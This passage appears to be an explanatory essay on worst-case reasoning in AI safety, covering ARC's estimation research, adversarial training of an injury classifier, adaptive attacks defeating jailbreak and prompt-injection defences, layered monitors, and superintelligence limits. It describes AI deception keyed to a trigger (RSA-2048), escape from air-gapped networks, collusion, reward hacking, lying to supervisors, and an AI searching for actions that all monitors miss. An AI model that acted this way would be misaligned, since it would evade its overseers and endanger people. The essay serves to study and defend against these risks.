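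These explanations would be for computers to use. They might be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, so the programme differs from most attempts to interpret networks.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Take a network M with parameters θ, which receives a context c and a random input x. ARC conjectures that for every kind of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

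1. G takes no longer than running M about 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts c, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same effort:

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

The context prevents π from simply containing the answer. A short explanation can't contain the answers for every context, so it has to describe how the network works.

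The plan needs an estimator that does far better than sampling. ARC reasons that networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, should leave more room for improvement. An estimator that never does worse than sampling, even on networks with hardly any structure, should therefore do much better on highly structured ones.

This version of the principle covers every θ, including parameters that an unlimited adversary has chosen. It also gives the defender unlimited computation to find π. A useful method would have to find the explanation efficiently, and the theorems on backdoors suggest that this may be impossible for a finished network that someone has obfuscated. ARC's solution is to build the explanation while the network trains, recording each new piece of structure as it appears. In this "train and explain" version, finding π should take at most about as long as training. ARC would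 accept doubling the cost of training to avoid a catastrophe.

The results so far concern a third version, which requires the estimator to match sampling on average over randomly chosen networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove it for one type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP passes a list of n numbers through several layers, each of which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number. Here the weights are random, and the aim is to estimate the average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

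Sampling pushes about 1/ε² inputs through the network, at a cost of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues push a description of the whole distribution through instead. They track the averages of the numbers in each layer, then how the numbers vary together, then finer measures of how far their distribution is from a normal one. More accurate estimates need more of these measures, which statisticians call cumulants. To reach a squared error of order ε², the costs are:

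| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant method | n²/ε² |
| Cumulant method with compressed storage | n/ε² |

The last row applies only when ε² is at most about 1/n². The method then beats sampling by a factor of about n, ignoring constants. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, which matters most for ARC's purpose.

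The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions in each layer, although the experiments used a more common function. The bigger limitation is that the proofs bound only the average error over random weights. An adversary who chose the weights could pick ones for which the error exceeds that bound, and training also produces weights that would be very unusual among random ones.

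ARC hopes to use explanations to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. Given the right description of its structure, a trained network might look like a typical member of some narrower family, and average-case methods would then apply to it. But ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

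Results on trained language models have been less encouraging. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods based on the models' internal activations beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

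In 2025 ARC recommended a series of posts about the obstacles it faces, written by David Matolcsi, who had recently left the organisation. He thought the ambitious version of the plan had practically no chance of working. His colleagues, as he understood it, usually gave it a 10–20% chance.

He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appear together in its training data, and the reasons for that lie in American history. An explanation of the model has to include some such facts as assumptions. But if "Obama follows Barack" can be an assumption, "the model behaves well when asked to" might be one too, and then the explanation can't reveal deception. He also worried that the search for explanations would run out of computation before it reached anything relevant to safety. If a model has learned that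 apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, the search could use up its computation deriving a theory of gravity that the model doesn't have.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had become clearer, and that it now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a model playing chess against a known program. ARC would take a fact as given only if it concerns data from the outside world, and would prefer simple facts. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. He also thought ARC no longer needed to decide in advance what deserves explaining, because one explanation of the model's learned structure should help answer almost any question about the model.

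This makes the plan easier to test, so Christiano hopes it will succeed or fail sooner. It doesn't yet show that the plan works for models trained on real data. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of unexplained facts.

The hardest case Matolcsi raised for the estimates themselves came from Christiano. A deceptive AI decides to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number the same size as N in the factoring example. Someone may factor it one day, and the AI can check the answer by multiplying. But a randomly generated input has less than one chance in 10^300 of containing a factor. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be negligible, and training to reduce it would hardly change the AI. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, and Matolcsi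 knew of no proposal for one.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano, who had spent part of the intervening time advising the US government on AI, announced in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026 that he had become the organisation's executive director. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

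He argued that most current methods could fail together. Efforts to shape what a model learns all fail if very capable models end up doing whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the details. Monitoring fails once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. Better detection would still help, but developers might have no good response to what they found. They might gain months or years of extra time, which he expected to be chaotic. He therefore wanted work on a fundamentally different approach to be under way before then.

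ARC's approach depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano considers very likely, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, so he hopes gradient descent can find explanations for the patterns it produces. He puts the chance that it can at less than 50%. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

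He wrote in the comments that one of the main arguments against the project is that existing methods may be good enough in principle but still fail because developers apply them badly, which he thinks is fairly likely. He estimates that existing methods could work in 70–80% of cases, and a technical person could do a lot of good there by making sure developers use them properly. The case for ARC then depends partly on Steinhardt's point about neglected worlds, and therefore on how few people are preparing for the remaining 20–30%.

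A commenter objected that 20–30% was far too low. The commenter thought that companies mostly adjust their training environments and hope for the best, and that nothing they use on real products could work on much stronger systems. The commenter also said that some companies had supervised their models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking other companies. Christiano replied that he counts such adjustments as existing methods and is more optimistic than the commenter that they will help. If the commenter is right, the case for a backup plan is stronger, but ARC's own plan is no more likely to work.

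Another objection was that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation they are in, so no analysis of the model's computation can reveal which of its actions are acceptable. Christiano's replies to other commenters only partly address this. He expects ARC's methods to answer precise questions, such as how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, but not to produce a statement such as "the model is trying to take over". That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. It wouldn't rise if the AI could take over in a way that no investigation would uncover, which is the same problem as in the example of the diamond and the camera. Christiano has some ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself, but says they are far from complete.

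ARC is still far from facing that problem in practice. Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He said that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of those networks has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. He thought that if the bet was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

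## When does assuming an unlimited adversary stop being useful?

Research that assumes an unlimited adversary has produced precise problems and a few theorems, but no method that protects a trained language model from one. The assumption stops being useful when a developer has to choose among existing methods, because an unlimited adversary defeats them all and so gives her no way to compare them.

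Take proposals A and B from the earlier table of weak, strong and very strong adversaries, and add an unlimited adversary that always wins:

| | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Unlimited | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A succeeds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposal B succeeds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case used to favour B. Now both proposals score zero, and so would a proposal to take no precautions at all.

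The new column doesn't change which proposal has the higher average either. If the unlimited adversary appears with probability r and the other three situations keep their relative odds, A's average falls to 0.889 × (1 − r) and B's to 0.78 × (1 − r), so A stays ahead unless r is 1. A situation in which every option fails can't affect the choice between them, but it can affect whether to build the AI at all. If r is 20%, A's chance of success is 71%, and a developer who would have gone ahead at 89% might decide to wait.

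She could rank A and B by how strong an adversary has to be to defeat each one. Testers rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes each withstands an expert with specified tools. Any safe would fail if the expert had unlimited time, but buyers still find the ratings useful.

### No free lunch

In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Steinhardt expressed doubts about worst-case assumptions. He said machine learning problems are usually impossible to solve in the worst case because of the no free lunch theorem.

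Suppose a program has to label eight possible inputs 0 or 1, and has been given the right labels for six. The other two could have any of four combinations of labels. Whatever the program predicts, one combination makes both predictions right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong. Every program therefore has an average score of 50% over the four combinations and a worst score of zero, even if it ignores the six labels it was given. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example by showing that, if all possible worlds count equally, no learning method does better on average than any other on inputs it wasn't trained on.

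Another commenter thought the theorem made worst-case problems too easy. If every method has the same worst case, the crudest one is already optimal, so researchers have to turn to averages to make progress. The reply was that developers need an acceptable method, and the best available worst case may be unacceptably bad. The commenters eventually agreed that finding the method with the best worst case is usually easier than finding the one with the best average. Finding a method whose worst case is good enough is harder, and in machine learning typically impossible.

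A lot depends on the goal, however. One commenter granted that nobody can predict well in the worst case but thought it sensible to ask for low regret, which means making few more mistakes than the best strategy on a fixed list. Say that a forecaster follows one of N advisers on each of T days. A standard method is to pick an adviser at random, with better odds for those who have done well so far. Its expected regret is at most

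√(T · ln N / 2)

even if an adversary chooses what happens each day, as long as the adversary can't foresee that day's random pick. With 100 advisers and 10,000 days, this comes to about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5% of the days.

The guarantee only limits how many more mistakes the forecaster makes than his best adviser. If that adviser is wrong on 4,000 days, the forecaster may be wrong on about 4,150. The guarantee also helps only if he can survive his mistakes. An AI that could take over the world might need only one mistake to do it, so low regret is too weak a guarantee against takeover.

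The same commenter hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner was also a sensible worst-case goal, though he said nobody yet knew whether it was feasible. Unlike prediction, this goal requires hardly any knowledge. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't guarantee that it won't hurt anyone by accident, since there might be a person behind any door, but it can avoid trying to hurt anyone, whatever the building is like.

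The robot's developers are in a worse position than the robot. They have to use the behaviour they have seen to predict how it will behave in situations they haven't observed. The no free lunch theorem applies to them, so they need some assumption about how training shapes behaviour.

### Making only part of the problem worst-case

Steinhardt recommended partial specification, in which a researcher makes a few statistical assumptions and treats everything else as worst-case. In 2016 he had published a method of this kind for estimating how often a model is wrong on new data without knowing the right answers.

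A simplified version uses three classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. Each has an unknown accuracy that is better than chance and doesn't depend on whether the right answer is yes or no. The main assumption is that, for a given right answer, the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability

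m₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This can be rearranged as 2m₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). The other two pairs give similar equations, and together the three equations determine all three accuracies:

2a₁ − 1 = √[(2m₁₂ − 1)(2m₁₃ − 1) / (2m₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose that the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is then √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so we can work out that the first classifier is right 90% of the time without knowing the correct answer to any question.

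But the estimate can be badly wrong if the classifiers share a blind spot. Three copies of the same model agree on everything, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 100%, however often they are wrong. Steinhardt said the statistical assumptions in his own method were not really reasonable, which made it far too brittle in practice.

A safety team can similarly assume the worst about an AI's aims while measuring its abilities. The team's conclusions then depend on those measurements as much as the formula depends on mistakes being independent.

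### Attackers who are limited in the wrong way

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have had more than a decade to find out which adversaries are worth assuming. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In the standard version of the problem, the attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y. He looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error L:

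maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a small limit on it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used roughly these rules, often giving security as the reason. The team looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

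A common example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. He could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so the cars need to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, because his viewers don't mind an obvious change. The measure of a change's size is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but usually counts as a large change.

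Researchers often let these attackers know everything about the classifier, which made them unrealistically strong, but the attackers could make only tiny changes, which made them unrealistically weak. A defence against them might be harder to build than necessary and still fail against someone who makes larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues want threat models that are based on the goals of real attackers and are non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds. A threat model with an unlimited adversary is trivial if that adversary defeats every defence.

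They also accept that a defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Companies use statistical malware detectors knowing this, for instance to catch known types of malware from unsophisticated attackers, or to speed up analysis of malware that has already succeeded by sending it to the right experts.

### An attempt at very high reliability

Redwood Research, Shlegeris's group, aimed for a much higher standard. It wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never made a particular kind of mistake. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a task simple enough for ordinary people to judge. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was newly injured. The researchers hired people to find injuries the classifier missed, trained it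 on those examples, and had people attack it again.

While the project was under way, Steinhardt predicted that full robustness would be impossible with the techniques of the time. He expected that even a fairly restricted adversary would be impossible to stop without reducing ordinary accuracy, but he thought people would learn something from the attempt.

The extra training roughly doubled the average time people needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories didn't suffer, but the classifier still missed 2 injuries out of 2,447, the same number as before.

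How much a doubling is worth depends on the attacker. If the chance of finding a failure is the same in every minute, the averages with the tool imply these probabilities:

| Time the attacker has | Finds a failure before training | Finds a failure after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32% | 17% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 68% |
| 2 hours | 99.99% | 99% |

The training helps a lot against an attacker who gives up after five minutes, but very little against one who keeps trying for an afternoon.

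Four months later, Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to find a description of a plainly violent death that the classifier rated as having a 0.1% chance of being an injury. Most of the training examples had been borderline cases, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting the last set. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. He thought the results showed that robustness would be hard to achieve, but not that it was impossible.

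He also thought the team had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. The classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, so a model that was "trying its best" could still fail. Taking over a data centre and feeding its operators false information requires great skill, and an AI with that skill can avoid the catastrophe by not doing it. A robot's accidents differ from its deliberate violence in the same way. The classifier's misses are therefore weak evidence that no AI could reliably refrain from a takeover. They are better evidence against relying on such a classifier to catch an AI that attempts one.

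### Attackers who adapt

By 2025 many researchers were publishing defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. The researchers usually tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks that used little computation.

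*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences against attackers who knew the design, adapted to it and had plenty of computation. The attacks came from several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

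Here too, the results don't show which defence a developer should use. None of the 12 proved robust, but Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers, because the tests differed from one defence to another. They tested whether each defence worked at all and left open how much effort an attacker would need to break it, which is more useful to a developer who has to use one of the 12 anyway.

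The attackers in these tests were people and existing algorithms, not a superintelligence. The original tests had used far too weak an adversary, and replacing it with a realistic one reversed most of the results. Assuming an unlimited adversary would have added nothing to what the tests showed about these defences, but it would matter for a defence that the realistic attackers failed to break.

### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

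Bruce Schneier, whose term "security mindset" Yudkowsky took up, has also written an attack on worst-case thinking. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, had in mind the public response to terrorism, and people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He makes four objections:

1. It considers only the risks of a decision and ignores the benefits.
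2. It assumes that whoever proposes something must prove that the nightmare is impossible.
3. It can support either side of an argument. If planes fly through volcanic ash, they may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs for transplant may arrive too late.
4. It replaces what people know with what they can imagine.

The first objection is weak against Christiano's use of the worst case to choose a research problem, because studying a hypothetical AI uses only the researchers' time. It is much stronger against someone who wants to ban a system because she can imagine it causing a disaster.

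AI policy is an example of the third. The worst result of building a powerful AI may be that it takes over, and the worst result of waiting may be that a more careless company or country builds one first. A worst-case thinker can recommend either course, depending on which disaster she thinks of. To choose, she has to ask how likely each disaster is and how much her decision would change that likelihood, and then she is no longer reasoning from the worst case alone.

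On the second objection, Schneier's own rule is that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Under that rule, a company that wants to release a much more capable AI would have to justify the release, though he wouldn't demand proof that disaster is impossible.

Schneier's fourth objection is weaker when an intelligent adversary is involved. An attacker may deliberately choose an attack that has never happened, so a defender has to imagine some attacks rather than learn about them all from experience. The objection is fair if she treats every attack she can imagine as likely, without asking who would carry it out and with what resources.

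### Is catastrophic misalignment too speculative to plan for?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more specifically to planning around superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, treats AI as a powerful tool that people and institutions can keep under control, as they have with earlier technologies. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

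Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI with a badly misunderstood goal would ever get enough power to do great harm. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. An AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine the AI's internals and use other AIs to help detect the deception.

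Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual alternative to worst-case evaluation, which is to calculate an average. An average requires the probabilities p(s), and they argue that nobody has a sound basis for these in the case of AI catastrophe. There is no set of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Given this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong, over planning for the worst case. Examples include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences for critical infrastructure.

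Their most important argument is that the best policy against a superintelligence can make things worse against ordinary criminals and ambitious governments. If only a few organisations may build powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily. But a few companies would then have a great deal of power, and many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. They admit that a policy that works better against ordinary adversaries can also make things worse against a superintelligence, since releasing models openly could make it harder to control.

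Critics dispute the premises. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will remain like earlier technologies.

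The argument from gradual trust also assumes that AIs can fail safely during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited and that investigators worked out much of what had happened. That answer is reasonable for agents of that ability, but much less reassuring for an AI that could do irreversible harm in its first serious failure. The two sides disagree about whether such an AI is coming.

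### How developers set limits in practice

AI companies already plan around bounded adversaries, for example by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has to reconsider its safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The adversary here is a group of people with an AI's help, so the threshold doesn't address what the AI might do on its own.

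In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case resembles the safety story Coral asked Amber for, and it puts the burden of justification on the developer, as Schneier wants. A developer might argue that her AI won't escape from a particular network because it lacks the ability, because it wouldn't try, or because staff would stop it in time.

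Suppose she relies on ability, and the AI has failed all 100 independent test attempts to escape. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an AI that could make 50 attempts in real use would have a 78% chance of escaping at least once. The safety case therefore has to include a limit on the number of attempts, like Coral's limit on password guesses, and reasons to think the AI was really trying in the tests.

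An unlimited adversary would make every argument from ability worthless. That is too strict for today's systems, whose inabilities are often real and measurable.

### When several defences fail together

Most developers hope to combine several imperfect defences. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much this could help. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is still 10%, which is ten times that of a single method that fails 1% of the time.

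Even a small overlap matters. Suppose each method still fails 10% of the time, but a shared cause defeats all ten in 1% of cases and the methods otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be with full independence. Adding ten more methods with the same weakness would leave the risk at 1%.

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes among seven alignment methods. Three of them are cheap to add to current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They also considered debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Their judgements on these five were:

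| Condition | Cheap methods at risk | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay extra for safety | 0 of 3 | unclear | not at risk |
| Ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 3 of 3 | at risk | not at risk |
| Models become deceptive early in training | 3 of 3 | not at risk | at risk |
| AIs collude with each other | 2 of 3 | at risk | not at risk |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other areas | 3 of 3 | at risk | not at risk |
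| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | 3 of 3 | at risk | not at risk |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | 3 of 3 | at risk | at risk |

Combining the three cheap methods would give a company little extra protection in five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, though they note that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. The other two methods, iterated amplification and Scientist AI (a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals), had few weaknesses in the analysis. But they would be expensive or less capable, so companies might not use them.

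Dung and Mai stress that all this is tentative. "At risk" means only that a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, and the number of conditions in which a method is at risk isn't a probability. Some of the judgements are also shaky. For instance, in their summary they treat iterated amplification as not at risk from deception or collusion, but in their discussion they say that AIs trained this way may be prone to both.

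The analysis still supports choosing an additional defence by how often it fails when the existing one does, rather than by its overall failure rate. Suppose a developer's existing defence fails 10% of the time. She could add one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing defence fails too, or one that fails 30% of the time independently. Both defences would fail together 5% of the time with the first option and 3% with the second, so she should choose the second, even though it is much worse by itself.

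An intelligent adversary can defeat even independent layers. Suppose each of ten monitors misses a different random 10% of harmful actions. Then one harmful action in ten billion gets past all of them. An AI that takes harmful actions at random will almost certainly be caught, but one that can predict the monitors' reactions and search through ten billion actions has a 63% chance of finding one they all miss. If the AI can search without limit, it will find such an action whenever one exists, however many monitors the developer adds. All ten monitors therefore depend on the same assumption, that the AI can't search through enough actions or can't predict the monitors well enough.

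## Should failures that need far-superhuman intelligence count for less?

An AI that can search without limit doesn't exist, and weaker ones will come first. Researchers with limited time might therefore give less weight to a failure if only a far-superhuman AI could cause it. The argument goes like this:

1. Weaker systems come before far-superhuman ones.
2. Some failures can't happen in the weaker systems, because causing them takes more ability than those systems have.
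3. By the time such failures can happen, people will have better tools, more experience with capable AIs, and AIs to help them.
4. Today's work on those failures is therefore worth less than today's work on failures that can happen sooner.

The conclusion is about how to spend research time now. Someone can accept it and still think a far-superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous to build.

### Escape through unknown physics

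Suppose developers train an AI on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any network. A sufficiently intelligent AI might discover a physical effect that no human knows about and use it to send a signal across the gap. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris takes this possibility less seriously than Yudkowsky does because he thinks an AI is less likely to become that capable so suddenly during training. He also thinks a misaligned AI would probably find it easier to wait until it is connected to the internet and then kill everyone. Developers will want to connect a powerful model early on because that is how they make money from it.

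His example shows that the discount applies to a route and not to the disaster at the end of it. A takeover by way of unknown physics may deserve little attention today, but an AI with much less ability might manage a takeover by ordinary means. The following examples differ in how much ability they need:

| Failure | Ability it needs | Would weaker systems show it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a high score by exploiting a faulty test | Today's models have it | Yes |
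| Breaking out through a badly configured network | Skilled hacking | Yes |
| Lying to a supervisor about work she can't easily check | Roughly human-level | Partly, since a good liar leaves little evidence |
| Sending radio signals by varying how a computer uses its memory | Expert engineering with known physics | Probably |
| Sending signals by a physical effect unknown to people | Far-superhuman science | No |

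Only the last one should clearly count for less. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, already happens. Ordinary deception is harder to classify, because a far-superhuman AI would be much better at it, but weaker AIs can do it too.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, that they deliberately kept Sable not far beyond human ability, partly to show that an AI needn't become superintelligent quickly to be extremely dangerous.

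### A worked weighting

To compare two failures, a researcher can multiply three numbers:

value of today's work = c × f × r

Here c is the chance that safety still depends on methods designed by people, rather than by later AIs, when the failure becomes possible. The chance that the failure happens in that case is f, and r is the share of that risk that a given amount of work today would remove. The numbers below are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far-superhuman AI.

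| | c | f | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term failure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Far-superhuman failure, gradual takeoff | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0032 |
| Far-superhuman failure, abrupt takeoff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.032 |

In the gradual case, if people rely only on their own methods, the far-superhuman failure has a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the near-term failure. Work on the near-term failure is still worth over five times as much, because AIs will probably be doing most of the safety work by the time the far-superhuman failure could occur, and researchers today can do little about systems they have never seen.

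If takeoff is abrupt, people have little time to develop new methods, so c rises to 0.8. Early work also matters more because hardly any later work will replace it, so r rises to 0.05. Together these changes reverse the order, and both are necessary. If r stayed at 0.02, the far-superhuman failure would score only 0.016 even if c were 1, which is below 0.018. An abrupt takeoff is therefore a reason to work on far-superhuman failures only if useful work on them can be done now.

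Nobody knows whether takeoff will be abrupt. If the probability that it will be is t, the far-superhuman failure's expected score is 0.0032 + 0.0288t, which exceeds the near-term failure's 0.018 when t is above about 51%. But an abrupt takeoff would also leave less time for near-term failures to happen. If it halved their score, the threshold would fall to about 39%.

The weighting also treats the two failures as equally bad. If people could recover from the near-term failure but not from the other, the second score would need a multiplier for severity. Even with a gradual takeoff, a multiplier of about 5.6 would make the two scores equal.

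Help from later AIs is a reason to lower c, but lowering r as well would count the same discount twice, because r applies only when that help has failed to arrive or people can't trust it. Earlier human work would be most useful in those cases. Raising r to 0.05 in the gradual case brings the score to 0.008, which is still less than half that of the near-term failure but no longer negligible.

### Some things no intelligence can predict

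Some failure stories may also deserve less weight because they require things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider an AI with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They point out that many systems are chaotic, so any small uncertainty about them grows exponentially. Detailed weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days, when the historical average for the place gives a better forecast.

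Heninger (2023) works through the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If D is the width of a bumper and δ is the initial uncertainty, the ball becomes unpredictable after about

n = ln(D/δ) / ln 5

bounces. An atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and 5^12 is about 244 million, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, roughly the width of a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would allow only eight or nine more bounces of reliable prediction.

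This rules out one kind of failure story. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building weapons that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

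Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. If a superintelligence could simulate a person's brain exactly, it could try millions of messages on the copy and send the one that worked best. But parts of the brain behave chaotically, and uncertainty about them can make a prediction useless in less than a second. The AI would have to rely on general rules about how people tend to react, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts thinks the upper limit on persuasion could be fairly low, but it hadn't yet checked how far the most skilled human manipulators can get.

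But an AI can often do without prediction. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* notes that a pinball machine's computer opponent could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on Heninger's post *You can't predict a game of pinball* said that the better you can control an outcome, the less you need to forecast it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions that vibrating a double pendulum fast enough holds it upright, even though it normally swings chaotically. An AI could also correct its plan after every step or, as a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested, choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

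*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that the argument from chaos could rule out things people already do, since they build aeroplanes and win wars despite the chaos around them. To show that a superintelligence couldn't outwit humanity, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which seems very unlikely given how much scientists still discover.

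Heninger and Johnson don't deny that a superintelligence could be far better than people at many tasks. Their argument is a good reason to ignore scenarios that need perfect foresight, but it hardly affects those that involve hacking or weapons design. It also doesn't apply to the escape through unknown physics, where the obstacle is an undiscovered law rather than a chaotic system.

### Could people with weaker AIs hold their own?

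Computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), drew a stronger conclusion from similar premises. They expected AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking. But they distinguished AIs with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes certain tests, from AIs with long-term goals, such as running a country or taking over the world. A misaligned AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people aided by AIs with short-term goals.

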